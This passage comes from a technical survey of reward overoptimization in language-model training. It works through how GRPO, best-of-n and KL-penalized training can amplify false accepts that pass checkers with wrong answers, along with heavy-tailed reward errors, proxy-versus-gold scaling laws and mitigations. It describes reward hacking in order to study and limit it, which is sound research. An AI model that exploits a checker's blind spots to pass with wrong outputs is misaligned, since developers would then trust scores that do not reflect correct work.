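Real language models also share parameters across outputs, so making one solution more likely changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, 2026) call a group of outputs whose probabilities rise and fall together a *strategy*. On mathematics problems, they found that solutions using the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions using different methods did. They also proved, under assumptions about learning rate and output length, that GRPO concentrates on a single strategy with high probability, and that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent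 this when one strategy's reward is far enough above the others', relative to β.

Even exact optimization can raise the false share, the fraction of passing outputs that are wrong, if training can only make whole methods more or less likely. Suppose 20% of base outputs use an honest method that passes 60% of the time, always with correct answers, and 0.1% use a trick that always passes with a wrong one. The remaining outputs all fail. The base false share is 0.8%, and it stays there if the policy can adjust each output's probability separately. If training can only scale each method as a whole, it weights methods by their average reward, and the trick gains a factor of exp(0.4/β) over the honest method. The false share is then 31% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. The trick gains this advantage because it passes more reliably, and the advantage disappears if the model can learn to avoid the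 honest method's failures.

Finite groups distort the ratios too, because training can directly reinforce only the passes it samples. *F-GRPO* (2026) finds that small groups can preserve rare correct solutions because they seldom trigger an update, and that very large groups preserve them because they sample broadly. Medium-sized groups update often but still miss rare solutions. The same reasoning applies to rare false accepts. On the easy prompt, 83% of groups of eight contain a pass, but only 0.8% contain a false accept, so most updates reinforce only correct answers. On a prompt where a false accept is common and correct answers are rare, most updates reinforce the error.

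Mroueh proved that if a trained model stays close to the ideal policy, its pass rate stays close to the ideal pass rate. But when the false share is low, even a small departure from the ideal policy can change it by a large factor. On the easy prompt, moving 1% of the ideal policy's outputs from correct answers to false accepts would triple the false share, from 0.5% to 1.5%, without changing the pass rate.

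## What changes when passing outputs are also ranked by a score?

When the reward is only pass or fail, the ideal tilted policy leaves each prompt's false share unchanged. Many systems also rank the passing outputs by a score. A coding system, for example, may run unit tests and then use a reward model to choose the highest-scoring program that passed. Optimization then favors higher scores among passing outputs, so if false accepts tend to score higher than correct outputs, the false share rises even when training reaches its exact optimum.

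### A gap in score multiplies the odds

Suppose all correct passing outputs get the same score and all false accepts score D higher. The tilted policy then multiplies the odds of a false accept against a correct output by exp(D/β):

new odds = (b/a) · exp(D/β)

As before, a is the probability that a base output is correct and passes.

| D/β | Odds multiplied by | False share, easy prompt | False share, hard prompt |
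|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.6% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 21% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 94% | almost 100% |

With D/β = 8, false accepts on the easy prompt go from being outnumbered 200 to 1 by correct outputs to outnumbering them 15 to 1. At β = 0.1, this happens when false accepts score only 0.8 higher. Ranking is useful when correct outputs score higher, as in the top row, because it then filters out false accepts that the gate let through, even on the hard prompt.

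### Best-of-n depends on the top of the score range

Best-of-n can use a score too, by returning the highest-scoring output that passes. Iyengar proved that the accuracy of top-score selection tends to the precision at the top of the score range as n grows. For a gated system, that limit is

a · g_c(y) / [a · g_c(y) + b · g_w(y)], as y approaches the highest possible score

where g_c and g_w are the score densities of correct outputs and false accepts. Picking at random among passing outputs gives the average precision, a/(a + b), which can be very different. On the easy prompt, suppose correct outputs have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, while all the false accepts fall between 0.99 and 1. The average false share is 0.5%, but among outputs scoring above 0.99 it is 33%.

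In the worst case, every false accept scores higher than every correct output, so the developer returns a false accept whenever the sample contains one. It no longer helps that correct outputs outnumber false accepts. With 1,000 draws on the easy prompt, the risk rises from 0.5% to 63%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the whole curve, not just its limit. Let Q(u) be the share of correct outputs at score rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The accuracy of best-of-n is

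V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

At n = 64, 47% of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues proved that accuracy can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes accuracy by at most nδ. This is the n · b bound again, so a test with a few dozen samples cannot reveal a flaw that affects one output in 10,000.

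Selecting by score can work better or worse than selecting by pass/fail verdict. Iyengar selected the answer with the highest combined score from Weaver, a system that pools many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, that answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when he used judges' pass/fail verdicts. On GPQA, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, choosing the top-scoring patch worked better than using any pass mark he tried when there were at least two attempts.

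Gui and colleagues examined the highest-scoring responses, using 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, all on the coding task MBPP+, the top eighth of responses by score was less accurate than the average response. The reward models ranked every response, with no tests to filter them first. A gate would remove many of the wrong programs but leave those it fails to catch, and the experiment doesn't show how the reward models would rank those.

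### Heavy tails make extreme rewards cheap in KL

Reward models often have no maximum score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what a KL limit can do in that case. It defines the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(kx), grows without bound as x increases, for every positive k, so extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

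Their first theorem says that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, and scale everything below t down evenly. Those rewards are all larger than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

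(c/t) · ln[1 / P(reward > t)]

If P(reward > t) is 1/t², the logarithm is 2 · ln t, and the whole expression shrinks to zero as t grows. If P(reward > t) is e^(−t), the logarithm is t, and the expression stays at c however high the threshold is. With c = 10, the exact values are:

| Threshold (t) | New probability of exceeding t | KL with a 1/t² tail | KL with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
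| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 20 with the 1/t² tail and about 10 with the exponential tail. The KL figures for the exponential tail are above the minimum possible, but a gain of 10 still requires at least 7.6 nats. With 0.082 nats, the gain is at most 0.46. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that with light tails, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does.

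They then extended the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text and every distribution over whole texts corresponds to some set of token probabilities.

If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a policy can therefore get a very high proxy reward at almost no KL while its true quality stays at the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem proves less damage than the name implies. In the last row of the table, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are ordinary base outputs, so this policy does not make false accepts common. The harm is that the developer does not get the improvement that the rising reward seemed to show.

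The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They think it more likely that both reward and KL would grow, which could allow true quality to improve. They are more pessimistic when the KL budget is fixed. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the error, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the exploits are extreme enough, giving up some quality reduces reward only slightly and leaves more of the KL budget for exploits.

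### Why a pass/fail reward escapes, and how tails return

A reward of 0 or 1 can't be heavy-tailed. Its average never exceeds 1, and raising the pass rate by a given amount requires a fixed minimum KL divergence. The first theorem therefore doesn't apply to a pure pass/fail checker. It applies again when the developer adds an unbounded score for outputs that pass, because their rewards can then have any kind of tail.

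Tails also matter if the checker passes outputs that score above a threshold and the developer keeps raising the threshold. Each version of this checker gives only 0 or 1, but training approaches the base policy restricted to ever more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues analyzed this case separately and found that if the score's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of passing outputs falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of passing outputs grows without limit.

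Correctness does have an upper limit, and Gui and colleagues worked out that case. Suppose half of the outputs that get through a gate are correct, as on the hard prompt, and each one's score is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus an independent error. The share of correct outputs above the pass mark depends on the error's tail:

| Pass mark | 1/t² tail | Exponential tail | Normal errors |
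|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 73% | 87% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 94% |
| 5 | 61% | 73% | 99% |
| 10 | 55% | 73% | almost 100% |

A correct output needs an error above t − 1 to pass a mark of t, and a wrong one needs an error above t. With a 1/t² tail, the two become almost equally likely to pass when t is large, so a very high score carries almost no information about correctness. Raising the mark from 2 to 10 in this case takes another 4 nats of KL and lowers the share of correct outputs among those that pass from 80% to 55%. With an exponential tail, passing multiplies the odds that an output is correct by e, about 2.7, however high the mark is. With normal errors, the advantage of correct outputs keeps growing as the mark rises.

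Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that clipping a reward can misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to avoid huge losses. In a gated system, a bounded score can also still strongly favor false accepts. If scores run from 0 to 1, D can be as large as 1, and at β = 0.1 that multiplies the odds of a false accept by up to 22,026. Rescaling doesn't help best-of-n either, because picking the top score depends only on the order of the scores. Clipping changes the result only where it creates ties, which are then broken at random.

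### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The rewards from Pythia on random tokens and from Starling on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and a normal distribution has light tails. Starling's rewards on random tokens were harder to classify.

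The main numerical tool was the Hill estimator, which averages how far the largest values exceed a cut-off on a logarithmic scale. For a power-law tail, the estimate settles at a steady value as the cut-off moves, and for a 1/t² tail that value is 0.5. Starling's estimate on random tokens was about 0.2 for high cut-offs but fluctuated for lower ones. For Llama's texts, which are much closer to what a real base policy would produce, the estimate never settled.

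Samples of this size reveal little about the far tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) quotes a standard result for another method, which fits the values above a cut-off by maximum likelihood. The standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where ξ is the true shape (zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavy one) and m is the number of values above the cut-off. For the top 1% of 16,000 texts, m is 160, and the standard error for an exponential tail is about 0.08. A mildly heavy tail with a shape of 0.1 would be very hard to tell from an exponential one.

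To reach further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's reward. The best sequence it found scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. They then considered a policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. With α as the 1% share, its KL divergence is

α · (ln α + 1,339.70) = 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

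The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.70, but its KL of 13.35 nats is right. Its reported gain in average reward, 0.0257, follows from the rewards in its expression, 2.2377 and 0.3329, only if the base reward is negative. If the base reward is positive, the gain is 0.0190. Either gain is tiny for that much KL. With the same KL, a developer could keep only the best one in about 630,000 of Llama's own outputs.

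This is good evidence that the sequence is useless for exploiting Starling at low KL. It is weaker evidence about the reward model as a whole, because the search selected for high reward but not for plausible text. Over the 133 tokens, the log-probability averages about −10 per token, roughly what a random choice from Llama's 32,000 tokens would give. A fluent text that Starling overrates would have a much higher probability, but the search did not favor such texts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger search methods might find heavier tails.

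They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, choosing the error distribution themselves. True quality kept rising when the error was normal. When the error was heavy-tailed (lognormal or Student's t), quality rose and then began to fall, in most cases after 100 to 1,000 draws. Student's t tails are always heavy, but they get lighter with more degrees of freedom, so the fall begins later. In similar simulations by Gui and colleagues, accuracy with 30 degrees of freedom was still rising at 512 draws. A heavy-tailed error can therefore be harmless at any number of draws the developer will use.

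In one training run, Kwa and colleagues treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the text contained the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the model ended up writing little except "the". So training can produce such an exploit, at least when it is this easy to find and the rewards aren't clipped.

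Later papers may use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates tails separately for each prompt and recommends more cautious selection when they are heavy. But its scores lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many outputs score close to the maximum. No bounded score is heavy-tailed in the sense that Kwa and colleagues use, so finding one kind of tail is no evidence of the other.

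### Light tails are not enough if wrong answers vary more

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice, and they give a counterexample without it. True quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for outputs whose quality is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Every tail is light, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet as the score threshold rises, the average quality of outputs above it approaches zero, the base policy's average, because only mediocre outputs have errors large enough to reach extreme scores.

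Gui and colleagues proved a more general result for bounded quality and normal errors. If the size of the error depends on quality, the highest-scoring outputs come from the quality level where errors vary most. If that level is low, best-of-n does worse than picking at random once n is large enough.

For correct and wrong answers, this becomes a race between two groups of scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyzed the race with normal scores. Let correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 · ln n) standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the larger spread, the highest wrong score catches up at about

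n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is 2,981. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers n* to 7. The formula ignores how many answers are correct, which matters a great deal when a gate filters the answers first. On the easy prompt, using the actual numbers of correct and wrong passes raises n* in the first case from 2,981 to about 24 trillion. A gate that leaves few false accepts can therefore make this kind of failure irrelevant for best-of-n.

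Training can go further into the tail than any feasible number of samples. With normal scores, tilting multiplies the odds of a false accept by

exp[ (μ_w − μ_c)/β + (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²) ]

The difference in means is divided by β and the difference in variances by β², so a small enough β always favors the group with the larger spread. For the easy prompt, with the same gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, and with every failing output removed, this gives:

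| β | Odds of a false accept multiplied by | False share | KL from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.2% | 3.6 nats |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 3.7% | 14 nats |
| 0.15 | 341 | 63% | 34 nats |

Moderate training lowers the false share because correct outputs score higher on average. Stronger training then raises it far above its starting value. The last row assumes that wrong answers' scores remain normally distributed out to about eight standard deviations above their mean, which nobody can check by sampling. The wrong answers a real policy can produce may all score well below that.

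The pattern that causes this reversal seems to be common. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher mean scores across the settings they report, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality also explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. Alternatively, they suggest, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the earlier experiments may have used reward models with heavier tails.

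The shape of the overall score distribution is therefore a poor warning sign. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting n would improve accuracy on held-out data. They rated each predictor by the chance that it ranks a case where the limit helps above one where it doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. The spread of the top scores alone scored 36%. The accuracy of the top-scoring responses scored 98% and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 97%, but measuring either one requires correctness labels.

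Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping early that needs no labels. It fits two normal curves to a prompt's scores, treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated n*. With one reward model that was especially prone to the problem, the rule beat plain best-of-n on the prompts where extra samples hurt, and it used fewer samples. But if false accepts from a blind spot score above correct answers, the rule treats them as the correct answers. Yano and colleagues found this rare in their data, where correct answers usually had the higher mean.

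## What have experiments on proxy and gold rewards measured?

The theory of score tails explains how gold reward can rise and then fall, but not when the fall begins for a real reward model. Measuring that requires gold rewards for a very large number of outputs. Human judges would cost too much at that scale, so most experiments use a larger reward model instead.

### A reward model in place of human judges

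Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning.

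The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in gold reward, R, closely followed one curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. With a larger β, the gold reward starts to fall earlier. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve must be wrong near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

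Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

The gold reward in these experiments is itself a model's score, and it can be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with ten samples returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it returned a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 it returned an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and they measure agreement with the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between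 that model and what people want is a further source of error.

### Where the peak falls

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the position and height of its peak:

best-of-n: d* = α/(2β), peak gain = α²/(4β)

reinforcement learning: d* = exp(α/β − 1), peak gain = β·d*

α/(2β) is the position of the best-of-n curve's peak, though one figure caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score. The paper plots the fitted constants without listing them, so the table below uses invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, to show the curve's shape.

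| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0.00 |

The best-of-n curve is very flat near its peak. A developer who draws 60,000 samples instead of 1,400 wastes a lot of computation but loses only 7% of the gain. The gain always disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence, which here would take 200 billion samples, far more than anyone will draw. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain disappears at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Training can reach that point because its KL divergence isn't limited by the number of samples a developer can draw for one prompt.

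Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n before gold reward peaked and began to fall. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The difference in KL is another reason not to base a training run's KL budget on best-of-n results.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL. Stopping an unpenalized run early therefore works just as well in this setup, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best KL penalty beat no penalty, but this doesn't conflict with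 the earlier result because their unpenalized runs had gone far past the peak in gold reward.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes Gao and colleagues tried. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher score.

They also considered why gold reward falls at all. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normal. The expected quality at a given score then rises in a straight line with the score, with slope

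variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, gold reward rises half as fast as proxy reward but never falls, so something else must cause the observed fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, even in answers that are far too long.

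If that is the cause, collecting new labels during training should help. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the gain. Splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by β·d·ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They did not test this estimate, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

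### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the proxy reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The best known, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the model to favor the better response over the worse one more strongly than the base policy does. These methods might seem safe from overoptimization because they have no separate score to exploit.

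Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the models' win rate generally rose with KL and then fell. The smallest model's win rate fell almost at once, while the largest model's showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

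With loose KL penalties, models often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the later decline. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs of responses had little or no correlation with the quality of its own summaries, so it wasn't useful for detecting the decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The experiment supports a rise and then a fall in win rate, but doesn't determine the exact formula. Each win rate comes from only 256 posts, so its standard error is about three percentage points.

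Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many responses that appear in no comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of the first two responses have changed by the same factor from the base model. A policy that splits its outputs evenly between them can meet this condition, but so can one that almost always gives the third response, which is in neither comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move probability to responses outside the data without increasing the loss.

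### How much optimization the data can support

If the trouble comes from responses that the data don't cover, the right KL budget should grow with the amount of data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026).

Their model has a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant. A small p means that most comparisons concern responses that are useless for the prompt at hand, so p is a rough measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, any policy's average gain over the base policy satisfies

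gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain separately by K and by M.

For the KL bound, the base policy has seen no comparisons, so its choice of response is independent of the rewards. A general inequality limits the average of any quantity f under a new policy to the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Take f to be t times the reward's distance above its mean, where t is any positive number. For normal rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

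gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side has its minimum, σ·√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. This explains why gold reward at first grows roughly with the square root of KL.

For the data bound, M comparisons include at most 2M responses. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a prompt. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected gain from choosing the best of those, which is at most σ·√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)). This holds however the developer uses the comparisons, even if every label is correct.

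If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the data limit the gain to 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit to only 4.7.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near ln(pM), which is 8.0 nats in this example. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Each tenfold increase in data raises the recommended budget by 2.3 nats, which allows about ten times as many draws in best-of-n. The researchers do not estimate p for any real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a working budget than for choosing a first one.

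The paper's guarantee of what a developer can achieve is also weaker than its upper bound. The guarantee comes from choosing √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which replaces ln(1 + 2pM) with ln(p·√(2M)), apart from constants. In the example, that term falls from 8.7 nats to 2.0. The paper describes the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, but this holds only when M is very large for a given p. In the example, they differ by a factor of about 2.

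The theory also predicts that the gold reward plateaus rather than falls. The proxy that achieves the guarantee equals the expected gold reward given the data, so raising the proxy reward never lowers the gold reward on average. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed come from proxies that are overconfident about unfamiliar responses.

### Testing the data law

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data had 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the results measure how well the proxy generalizes to new prompts, not how much more labels for the same prompt would help. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward across values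 of n.

For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and one in M 57.1%. The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it can barely distinguish the predicted growth in √(ln M) from growth in ln M, because over these values of M, √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M, differing from one by at most about 4% of its range.

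The abstract's figure of 97–99% applies only to error-free labels. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to 95–96%, and ln M fitted slightly better than the predicted formula for the smallest one. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy with error-free labels, the predicted formula fitted significantly better than ln M. The tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

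These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. They support the claim that gains grow very slowly with data, but they are only indirect evidence for setting K near ln(pM). The researchers also did not train any policy, and they name human preferences and real training as the next tests.

### Choosing n with a few gold labels

A developer who has some gold rewards can look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called HedgeTune. As in the formula from Gui and colleagues, let Q(u) be the average gold reward at score rank u. The best n is where the slope of best-of-n's gold reward is zero:

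∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune estimates Q from a sample of outputs with both proxy and gold scores, then solves this equation numerically. In the paper's toy example, Q(u) is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), so the best outputs are around the 92nd percentile of proxy scores and those with the highest proxy scores are poor. The average gold reward with n draws is then proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. Using 12 or 13 draws gives the same average reward, at a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats. On a scale where the best possible output scores 1, one draw averages 0.19, 12 or 13 draws average 0.68, and 80 draws average 0.32.

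The expected gold reward of best-of-n can rise, fall and rise again as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also claim to prove that it has at most one peak or trough for any bounded gold reward. Suppose outputs are wrong in the bottom half of proxy scores, right from there to the 99th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.99th, and right above that. Best-of-n is then right 49% of the time with one draw, 93% with six, 6% with 500 and 63% with 10,000. The proof uses a theorem about averaging a fixed function over a family of distributions, but the function it averages changes with n. The claim holds if Q rises to one peak and then falls, which may well be common. Otherwise, HedgeTune can settle on a trough or on a peak that isn't the highest.

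A test of HedgeTune used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, and small proxies trained on the labels of a larger reward model. Where gold reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. The test also included *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n reached the peak and avoided the decline at large n. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which ignores the proxy.

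The tests used plenty of gold labels. The equation depends on gold reward near the top 1/n of scores, so a developer considering n = 1,000 needs gold labels for outputs that make up about 0.1% of the sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting those labels from a stronger but slower judge, but that judge's own systematic errors would then affect the choice of n.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

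The best n also depends on *coverage*, which here means how much probability the base policy gives to good responses. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) studied its role in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and proved that best-of-n suffers from overoptimization when n is large. When good responses are rare, finding one takes a larger n, which allows the proxy's error to grow. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so if the proxy's root-mean-square error is ε over base outputs, it is at most ε·√n over the outputs that best-of-n returns. For a response with a base probability of 1%, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 draws, so the error can grow up to 17-fold. At 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 draws, and the error can grow up to 173-fold.

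Their remedy limits how far the selected outputs can drift from the base policy's. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this limit is too conservative in practice because it penalizes good unusual responses as much as bad ones. Their method, *caution*, lowers each response's score according to how unfamiliar it is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. At selection time, the method uses the network's prediction error as a measure of how unusual a response is and subtracts a multiple of that error from its score. Training needs prompts and sampled responses, but no labels.

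They tested it with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the network only on GSM8K. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
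| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score worked best, so much of the gain there comes from discarding a bad proxy. Predicting the reward model's activity worked much better than predicting the output of a random network, which is the usual way to detect unfamiliar inputs. At the same penalty strength on GSM8K, the first reached 81.0% and the second 74.9% at n = 512.

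Penalizing unfamiliar outputs makes sense when exploits are rare and strange. It would do little against false accepts that the model writes often, like those that make up about 15% of passing programs in Zhang's experiments. The network would predict these familiar programs well, so the penalty would be small.

### What carries over to pass/fail checkers

The experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to this situation because its gold reward is whether the answer is right. Accuracy still fell by almost eight points on GSM8K, so a rise and fall doesn't require a graded gold reward. It depends on the graded proxy, because a larger n selects outputs with higher proxy scores.

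A checker that only passes or fails outputs gives every passing output the same score, so on any one prompt both accuracy and best-of-n's KL divergence level off as n grows. Fitting Gao's best-of-n formula to the early part of the accuracy curve would therefore predict a fall at KL divergences that best-of-n never reaches.

However, developers can easily turn a checker back into a graded score by choosing the program that passes the most tests or the answer that gets the most votes from a panel of judges. Accuracy can then fall as n grows, just as it can when a reward model ranks the outputs that pass.

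The data law carries over less well. If the gold reward is 0 or 1, the same proof works with σ = 1/2, and the KL bound becomes √(K/2), which is Pinsker's inequality again. But the data bound exceeds 1 once pM is above about 3, so it no longer limits anything. The counting argument behind the data bound still applies to a language-model judge trained on labeled answers, since the labels may contain no information about answers unlike those in the training set.

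The formula ln(pM) also doesn't give a safe KL budget for training against a pass/fail checker, because it concerns the average reward a policy can gain, not how common one kind of error can become. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, it allows 8.0 nats, but 6.9 nats are enough to move every output into a blind spot that initially contained one output in a thousand.

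## Does reinforcement learning only inherit a checker's errors, or amplify them?

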